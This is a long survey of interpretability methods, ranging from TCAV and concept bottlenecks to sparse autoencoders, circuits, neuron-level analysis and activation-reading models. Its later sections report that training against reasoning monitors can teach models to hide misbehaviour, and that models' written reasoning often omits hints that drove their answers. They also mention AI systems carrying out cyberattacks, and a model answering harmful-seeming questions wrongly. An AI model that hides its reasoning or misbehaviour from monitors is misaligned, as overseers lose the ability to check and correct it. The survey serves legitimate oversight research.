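Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives names to a network's individual units. It runs the network on images in which people have outlined and labelled objects, parts and materials. It then marks where a unit responds strongly and compares that area with the labelled regions. A common measure is intersection over union, the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover. If a unit responds to 100 pixels, the label "wheel" covers 80, and 60 belong to both, the two together cover 120 pixels and the score is 60/120 = 0.5. The method names the unit after the label with the highest score.

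In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) use the same procedure to name directions that combine many units, but they warn that gaps in the annotations can bias the results. A unit that responds to something nobody labelled will get a low score or a misleading name. A good match shows where a unit responds, but it doesn't show whether the output depends on that unit.

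### TCAV

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures that dependence. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept by example. For "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1. Let Φ be the network up to that layer, and Ψₖ the rest of it, which computes the score for class k. The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for input x, is

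Sₖ(x) = ∇Ψₖ(Φ(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of inputs from class k for which Sₖ(x) is positive.

Suppose a layer has two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). For four photographs of zebras, the gradients of the zebra score are (1, 1), (2, −1), (0, 3) and (−1, 0.25). The sensitivities are 1.4, 0.4, 2.4 and −0.4, so the TCAV score is ¾. Only the signs count, so a sensitivity of 0.4 adds as much to the score as one of 2.4.

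Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from ½. They used this test to discard "dotted", which had seemed important for zebras.

They also ran an experiment with a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, some of them wrong, and then removed the captions to see whether each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people used heat maps to judge whether a network had relied on the captions, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

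One network that grades diabetic eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate. TCAV gave one type of aneurysm a relatively high score for the mildest grade, although doctors associate it with the next grade up. A doctor who saw this result wanted the network to rely less on those aneurysms for mild cases. That correction would have been less obvious from an ordinary heat map.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

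TCAV's vector comes from a classifier, so it is a direction for detecting the concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues call this a decoding direction. The encoding direction is the direction the activations move in when the concept becomes stronger, and it can differ a great deal from the decoding direction.

Suppose a concept of strength α adds α to both activations in a layer, while something unrelated adds β to the second one only. The activations are then h = (α, α + β). The best detector reads only the first activation, since the second is noisy, so the decoding direction is w = (1, 0). Strengthening the concept raises both activations equally, so the encoding direction is s = (1, 1). One can estimate it from data with the formula

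s = cov(h, z) / var(z), where z = w · h.

Suppose the class score is the first activation minus the second, as in the example network. The score then equals −β, so it doesn't depend on the concept, and its gradient is (1, −1). The sensitivity along the encoding direction is 0, which is correct. Along the decoding direction w, the sensitivity is 1 for every image, which would give a TCAV score of 1. This is wrong because moving along w raises only the first activation, whereas a change in the concept always changes both.

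Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore use the decoding direction to find where a concept appears in an image and the encoding direction to test its effect on the output. Their method learns both directions together, without labelled concepts, and it recovered the true pairs in synthetic data. The covariance formula assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activations. If nearly every image of a cow also shows grass, the encoding direction for "cow" will partly represent grass too.

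### Which examples define the concept

A concept vector can pick up anything the chosen examples have in common. Kim and colleagues trained one on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because the executives wore suits. Kim and colleagues suggest training the classifier on two related concepts, such as striped against dotted, so that the vector captures the difference between them.

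*Explaining Explainability* (2024) finds that concept vectors can be entangled with other concepts, inconsistent from layer to layer, and dependent on the concept's position in the image. The vector also depends on which pictures are sampled. In the zebra example, a different set of striped pictures might give v = (0.28, 0.96), about 21 degrees from the first vector. The second sensitivity then becomes −0.4 and the TCAV score falls from ¾ to ½. *α-TCAV* (2026) shows that a score from a single vector can have a large variance, which may not vanish as the sample grows. Averaging over several vectors helps but takes more computation.

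### Concept bottleneck models

Probes and TCAV are used to look for concepts in a trained network, whereas a concept bottleneck model has them built in. Its first part predicts the concepts, ĉ = g(x), and its second part computes the answer from them alone, ŷ = h(ĉ). In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) applied this to grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and to identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They trained the second part in three ways: on the true concepts (independent), on the first part's predictions (sequential), or together with the first part (joint).

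| Model | Error in arthritis grade (0–3 scale) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

A user can intervene on a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can set that concept to "absent" and let the second part recompute the grade. In a simulation with recorded labels, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Interventions don't always help. One joint model, trained with little weight on concept accuracy, did slightly worse when given the true concepts, because its scores no longer represented the concepts they were named after.

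Concepts can also protect against some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the joint model misidentified 48%. Several species share an attribute such as a red wing, so it appears against several backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting the attribute.

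### Leakage

Suppose two species both have red wings, but the model's score for "red wing" is usually 0.95 for one and 0.85 for the other. The second part can tell them apart with a threshold of 0.9, although the concept is true of both. This is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with mutual information. Let C be the true concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, and Y the correct answer. The concept leaks information about the task if

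I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

A representation can also leak information about other concepts. If a user corrects the score to 1 in the example, the difference between the species disappears, and the answer may get worse.

A model can have low leakage without relying on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's leakage is low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

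Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined the bird data that Koh and colleagues had used. Classifiers given the attributes people had recorded for each photograph reached at most 37.5% accuracy in identifying species, while bottleneck models often exceed 70%. The records are noisy, with one annotator per photograph, so 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling. But when the researchers limited each concept score to a small patch of the image, the accuracy obtainable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the extra information had come from outside the patch.

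The usual training labels encourage this, because they give every photograph of a species the same attributes, including ones that are out of view. These labels agree with what annotators recorded for individual photographs only 82% of the time. Models match the training labels about 95% of the time, which they can't do from visible evidence alone. When a bird's legs are hidden, they infer the leg colour from the species. Even with small patches, scores for the body, wings and tail came mostly from the head, the most distinctive part.

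A test on concept embedding models, which store a whole vector for each concept, had a similar result. Blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 0.017 more than blurring a random part. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone reading the concept scores would have seen little sign of the change.

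Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird attributes, a model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unlabelled activations reached 73.3%, predicted the attributes about as well, and still improved when users corrected them. Without an extra training term that penalises wrong answers given after all the concepts have been corrected, the same kind of model hardly responded to corrections. Leakage is therefore compatible with useful interventions, but the 22 attributes don't explain the additional 26 percentage points of accuracy, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that they explain such a model only in part.

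### Interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin argues for interpretable models on the grounds that if a separate explanation matched a network on every input, people could use the explanation and discard the network. An explanation simpler than the network must therefore be wrong on some inputs, and in a decision about bail or surgery nobody can be sure that the case at hand isn't one of them. She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, especially when the inputs are already meaningful, such as a person's age and criminal record.

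The logical argument applies to explanations that imitate a network, but not to a counterfactual that someone has checked on the network itself. Such a counterfactual is true, though it covers only one change. The argument is harder to answer when people need assurance about the whole decision process, because Popoola and Sheppard hold that post-hoc methods can't provide it.

Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks were more accurate than the standard network on X-rays but less accurate on birds, so their results don't show which is more accurate in general. Kim and colleagues object that replacing a working network may be expensive.

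Many tasks also have no agreed list of concepts. Doctors grade arthritis by features such as bone spurs and the space in the joint, so that list exists before the model does, but nobody has such a list for recognising a face or continuing an arbitrary text. Labelling concepts for every training image also takes a lot of work. Newer bottlenecks avoid this labelling by taking concepts from other models or adding them after training, but *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that some of these concepts are not yes-or-no labels. A user who wants to correct one has to choose a replacement activation.

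Rudin's argument for inherently interpretable models seems strongest for tabular data whose columns are meaningful measurements. For photographs, the first part of a concept bottleneck model is still an unexplained neural network, and the bird audit shows how poorly its scores can match the concepts they are named after.

### Testing for a named invariance

A concept test can check whether a network is invariant to a property that someone has thought of. To test a face recogniser for invariance to glasses, a researcher can train a probe to detect them at a late layer and measure how the output changes as the layer's activations move in the direction that encodes glasses. If the probe does no better than chance and the output doesn't change, the network is probably invariant to glasses, at least for faces like those in the test. If the probe succeeds but the output doesn't change, the layer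 has kept the information and the measured output doesn't depend on it.

A concept bottleneck model must give the same answer to two images with the same concept scores, whatever else differs between them. This invariance doesn't extend to the concepts themselves, because a concept's score can depend on other parts of the image. For example, two birds with identical wings can get different wing scores because their heads differ, and the answer can then change.

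These tests can't find an invariance that nobody has named. A researcher who never thought of x3 could test the example network for any number of other properties without discovering that it discards x3. Similarly, if an X-ray network treated left and right knees alike, tests of the ten clinical concepts would not reveal it, because the side of the body isn't one of them. Searching for metamers doesn't require a list of concepts, because the search lets anything vary that the layer doesn't fix. A person can then try to name the differences. Invertible networks can also separate named concepts from the remaining variation.

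## Features and circuits

Probes and TCAV begin with a property that someone has named, whereas mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the network's computation, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide such an explanation into a "what", an algorithm simple enough for a person to follow, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out. Barez and colleagues trace this aim, which predates the term "mechanistic interpretability", to work in the 1990s that extracted finite-state machines, a simple kind of program, from recurrent networks.

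For the example network this is easy. The first hidden unit adds x1 and x2, the second measures how far the sum exceeds 1, and the output subtracts the excess. In a network with billions of weights, researchers must first decide what the parts are. Single neurons often looked like a poor choice. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was the wrong unit for understanding a network.

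### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write a layer's n activations h as a sum

h = a1·f1 + a2·f2 + … + am·fm,

where fⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is its strength. The number of features m is much larger than n, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input.

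For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart: f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and f3 = (−0.5, −0.87). If only f1 is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so a later layer can tell that only f1 is present. If f1 and f2 are both present, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and each feature seems half as strong as it is. If all three are present, they cancel and the activations are (0, 0). Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. It also makes neurons hard to interpret, since the first neuron responds to all three features.

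In 2022 Anthropic studied superposition in toy networks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one that had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns the activations into a longer list z of feature strengths, and its decoder turns that list back into activations:

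z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the SAE's estimate of one feature's direction. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z1| + |z2| + … + |zm|).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. Designers usually fix the length of the decoder's columns, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. Some versions, such as TopK, have no penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

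The true features don't always minimise this loss. Suppose f1 and f2 often occur together, each with strength 1. Describing them as two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. But their sum, (0.5, 0.87), also has length 1, so a single dictionary entry for the pair reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of λ. We can't tell from the activations alone which description matches what the network uses.

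### Random networks and random dictionaries

SAE dictionaries often have tens of thousands of features, so researchers grade them automatically. A language model sees text that activates a feature and writes a description of it. A model then uses the description to judge whether the right words are highlighted in new examples. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these grades depend on what the network has learned, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done for heat maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the models with random weights.

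In many settings, the trained and random models got similar grades and reconstruction scores. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, and the grades fell to about chance. The difference between trained and random models was larger for the smallest models, and Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

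A random network still passes on information about which token it received. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on the word "river", and that description will be correct even though the feature does not come from training the network. Heap and colleagues did find one measure that differed between trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few.

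Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They first tested whether SAEs can recover features known in advance. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real data, all four SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK, a related design, recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

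They then trained SAEs on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, holding one part of each SAE at or near random values and training the rest as usual. One baseline had random decoder directions, another had random encoder weights, and a third had decoder directions that could move only a limited distance from a random start.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
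| Automatic interpretability grade | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at targeted edits of the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline with limited movement is only partly random. Each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, which lets it learn a good deal because two random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. The results are stronger evidence against the scores than against SAEs. TopK's success in the artificial test shows that an SAE can find the right features, but these scores can't establish whether one has done so in a real network.

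### Finding a circuit by replacing activations

Researchers study circuits to learn how a network uses its features. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads and MLPs. Each component reads from the residual stream, a running total that passes through all the layers, and adds its output to that total. Two components in a circuit are connected when the later one uses what the earlier one added.

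Most searches for circuits rely on activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the model:

1. The clean run uses an ordinary prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and records every activation.
2. The corrupt run uses a similar prompt without the information that determines the answer.
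3. The patched run repeats one of these, but with one component's activation taken from the other.

Putting a component's corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting its clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient.

In the example network, let the clean input be (1, 1, 1), with hidden activations (2, 1) and output 1, and the corrupt input be (0, 0, 1), with hidden activations (0, 0) and output 0. Replacing the first unit's activation in the clean run with its corrupt value lowers the output from 1 to −1, while replacing only the second unit's raises it to 2. The choice of corrupt input matters because some inputs, such as (0, 1, 1), also give an output of 1, which leaves no difference in output to explain.

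Trying every possible circuit in a large model is impossible. The ACDC algorithm starts from the whole model and removes the connections whose replacement changes the output least, while faster methods estimate these effects from gradients. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score the resulting circuit C by its faithfulness,

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

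where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. G is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component at its corrupt value. A score of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the whole model. If m is simply the output of the example network, a circuit containing only the first hidden unit scores (2 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 2, so a score well above 1 is also a failure.

When testing a circuit, many researchers keep all of a component's outgoing connections intact if the circuit includes any one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections in the circuit.

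### Attribution graphs and their errors

Attribution graphs trace a computation through features instead of whole heads and MLPs. They rely on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but take an MLP's input and predict its output. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives a substitute model whose steps are features. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* presented this approach in March 2025 as a way to trace how a model responds to a single prompt. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) also replaces GPT-2's attention calculations with transcoders.

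Each node in the graph is an active feature, and each connection shows how much one feature contributes to another. If we fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt, these contributions add up, so we can trace them back from the answer to the words of the prompt.

The substitute model doesn't match the original exactly. If an MLP's output is y and the transcoder's is ŷ, the error is

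e = y − ŷ.

Adding the error e back at each layer makes the substitute give the original output for that prompt. The graph shows each error as a separate node, but nobody knows what the errors contain. If features contribute 1.5 to an answer's score and errors contribute 0.5, the graph explains three quarters of the score. The total would also be 2 if features contributed 5 and errors contributed −3, but a graph without the errors would be badly misleading.

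A transcoder with a small error can still have the wrong mechanism, because it learns only which outputs go with which inputs. The two small networks on which DeepLIFT's scores disagree compute the same function but apply their threshold at different steps. Either could replace the other without any error, but a graph of the replacement would show the threshold at the wrong step. Researchers therefore need to check a graph by changing the original model.

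### A circuit behind wrong answers

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gives wrong answers to users who seem to intend harm. They wrote 129 questions with two answer choices each and paired every question with a statement of harmful intent. The model answered all the questions correctly without these statements but only 62 (48.1%) with them.

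Some attention heads normally find the correct answer choice. They score each choice by multiplying a query from the position where the model answers by a key from that choice. If we write the query and key as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. Goel and colleagues found that refusal features in the query combined with harm-detection features in the key to lower the score of the correct choice.

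One pair of features can shift most of a head's attention. Suppose the score is 3 for the correct choice and 0 for the other, so the head gives the correct choice 95% of its attention. If the refusal and harm features together lower the correct choice's score by 4, to −1, its share drops to 27%.

Goel and colleagues then weakened a single refusal feature in the query, and accuracy rose to 93%, or about 120 questions. They also tested rival explanations, such as that the harmful context makes the model mistake the wrong answer for the true one.

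The recovery is strong evidence that the refusal feature helps cause the wrong answers. It is weaker evidence that attention is the only route, because turning down the feature may also affect other parts of the model. It also isn't clear that the model chooses wrong answers on purpose. A model that always did so would score 0%, while 48.1% is close to chance. The work covers one model and one kind of question, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary.

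### Many circuits for one behaviour

An intervention can confirm that a circuit works without ruling out other circuits that would pass the same test. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. Méloux and colleagues studied identifiability in networks small enough to test every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

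In one neural network, 85 circuits each reproduced the network's answers perfectly when run alone. An interpretation of a circuit assigned each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fitted the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and these have different intermediate steps. To test whether certain neurons carry out a step, they copied those neurons' activations from a run on another input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They tried two algorithms and found 159 assignments of steps to neurons that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

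When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates.

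Some of this multiplicity is harmless. In the example network, the two connections from x3 have weight 0, so a circuit can include either, both or neither. That makes four circuits for one calculation, and each further zero-weight connection doubles the number. But these connections can't explain why two different algorithms fit the same network, and choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one in these experiments.

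Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different circuits often express a single mechanism. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again and has to predict D. In five Pythia models, they ran ACDC separately on rare, intermediate and common tokens, and on a mixture. Three runs per condition gave 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences need not mean that the models copy rare tokens in a special way, because connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most groups' circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on tokens of the same frequency gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that each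 run of the algorithm finds one member of an equivalence class of circuits that do the same job, and they suggest keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests showed that the two behaviours used different mechanisms. The study doesn't rule out differences at particular token positions or among the features inside one component.

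The opposite mistake is also possible. Rai and colleagues showed that one faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using addition problems, questions about which object is in which box, and an equal mixture of the two:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
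| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores well on both tasks, but it is mostly a union of the addition and box circuits. It shares 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both.

A single task can involve several mechanisms too. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. One circuit's faithfulness fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question concerned the eighth object in the prompt instead of the first. They propose grouping examples by which connections seem to matter, then searching for a circuit in each group.

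Together, the two papers show that researchers can't count mechanisms by counting circuits. To test whether circuits share a mechanism, running each one on inputs other than those used to find it is better than comparing their connections. This test solves part of the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised, because circuits that work on each other's inputs may differ only in their location in the network, but it doesn't determine which algorithm they carry out.

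### Single neurons reconsidered

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and presented a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. This avoids training a second network and the errors it adds.

The broadest claim comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

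Cammarata helped find the original example of superposition in a vision model, a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, but now considers that interpretation mistaken because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination. In this account, neurons usually grow by adding related meanings. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether that neuron detects one thing or three is partly a matter of definition, and Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included.

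*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more measurements from Goodfire, this time on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is an easier test than telling apart passages on similar subjects. Tigges and colleagues also say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

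*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron in a large model is clear on its own, the model may therefore use far too many for a person to follow.

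*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to seemingly unrelated prompts about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

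In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

These findings weaken the case that researchers must use SAEs, but they do not solve the problem of identifiability. Méloux and colleagues built their circuits from individual neurons, in networks with only a few neurons per layer, and still found thousands of interpretations. Knowing what each neuron responds to narrows the range of possible algorithms but may not reduce it to one.

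### Complete explanation or narrower uses

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete explanation of a large network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal and have a measurable result. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail.

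Nanda (2025) supports this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model can tell that it is being tested. In that work, simply adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than complex methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued a full account of how networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that over the past year the team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more. Another is that AI systems have misbehaved seriously, including through cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know what led to these actions. The team is also developing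 ways to monitor activations directly.

Critics of this change think it will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods which examine a model's internals require more resources than methods which don't, but are judged by the same measure and have to score higher. As a result, work that scores well survives even if it explains little. Cammarata rejects the pessimism about complete explanation on other grounds, arguing that clear neurons make the prospects for studying whole networks far better than the field had assumed.

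Neurons may also serve the narrower aims. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without labelled examples steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

How much a complete explanation would add depends on its use. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from giving wrong answers in a known situation, any intervention that works is enough, even if ten other circuits would pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation need not be unique for such purposes. But for predicting what a model will do in a situation nobody has tried, it matters which circuit the model uses, because two circuits that agree on every tested prompt can disagree on a new one. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters,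 2026) identifies this kind of prediction as one of the field's original aims.

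## Explanations in words

People have to interpret a circuit diagram or a list of active neurons before it tells them anything. Language models can instead produce explanations in ordinary sentences. These come from three sources, which work from different evidence and learn from different rewards:

| Writer of the explanation | What it works from | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The conversation and its own processing | Mostly good answers |
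| An activation oracle | Activations and a researcher's question | Correct answers about the text behind the activations |
| A natural language autoencoder | An activation and no question | Text that lets another model rebuild the activation |

Training does not directly reward any of the three for correctly describing how the model computes its answers, so they all need outside checks.

### Written reasoning and planted hints

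Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model generates each token based on the earlier ones. But the text can also omit something that determined the answer, or give reasons that had no effect on it.

To test for omissions, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a cue that points to one option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model answers C without the cue and B with it, the cue changed the answer. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue. If the model argues for B purely from the subject matter, its reasoning is unfaithful, even if the argument looks sensible.

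In early 2025, models' written reasoning often did not match how they reached their decisions. Models that reason at length before answering, such as Claude 3.7, did better, but their reasoning still did not always match, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25*, a research round-up. It also covers evidence that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach the model to hide misbehaviour rather than stop misbehaving.

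A model can easily use a hint without mentioning it, because following a hint takes no written working. It is harder to leave out a long calculation that the model can finish only by writing down the steps, but newer models depend less on such steps. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He added that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability covers more than whether a model mentions hints. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

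### Models that answer questions about activations

Researchers can also train a second model to read the first one's activations. LatentQA trains the second model on activations from conversations with a known property. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. Researchers give the second model activations from the conversation, ask how the assistant engages the user, and train it to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

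Karvonen and colleagues named such models activation oracles. They found that the oracles answered better after learning a more general task, such as reproducing the text that came just before an activation.

An oracle lets a researcher ask directly, for example, whether a model represents that it is being tested. But the oracle's training answers are facts that researchers can read off the text, and nobody has a list of correct answers about a model's hidden states. The oracle must therefore generalise from questions about the text to questions about hidden states.

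A question can also suggest its own answer, so a plausible answer to a leading question is weak evidence that the activation contained that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it gave a made-up, unrelated story about users choosing a memorable brand name.

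In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training a model on behaviour as well as text. The model would train first on a large collection of experiments on another model, then on tasks with verified answers, and finally on plain-language questions, such as whether a chain of thought contributed to an answer or only rationalised it afterwards.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

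Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run the target model on ordinary text, with its weights fixed, and record an activation h at one layer.
2. Give h to the verbaliser, a copy of the target model, in the place where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes an explanation z of four or five short passages.
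3. Give only z to the reconstructor, a copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from. It returns an estimate ĥ.
4. Adjust both copies to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

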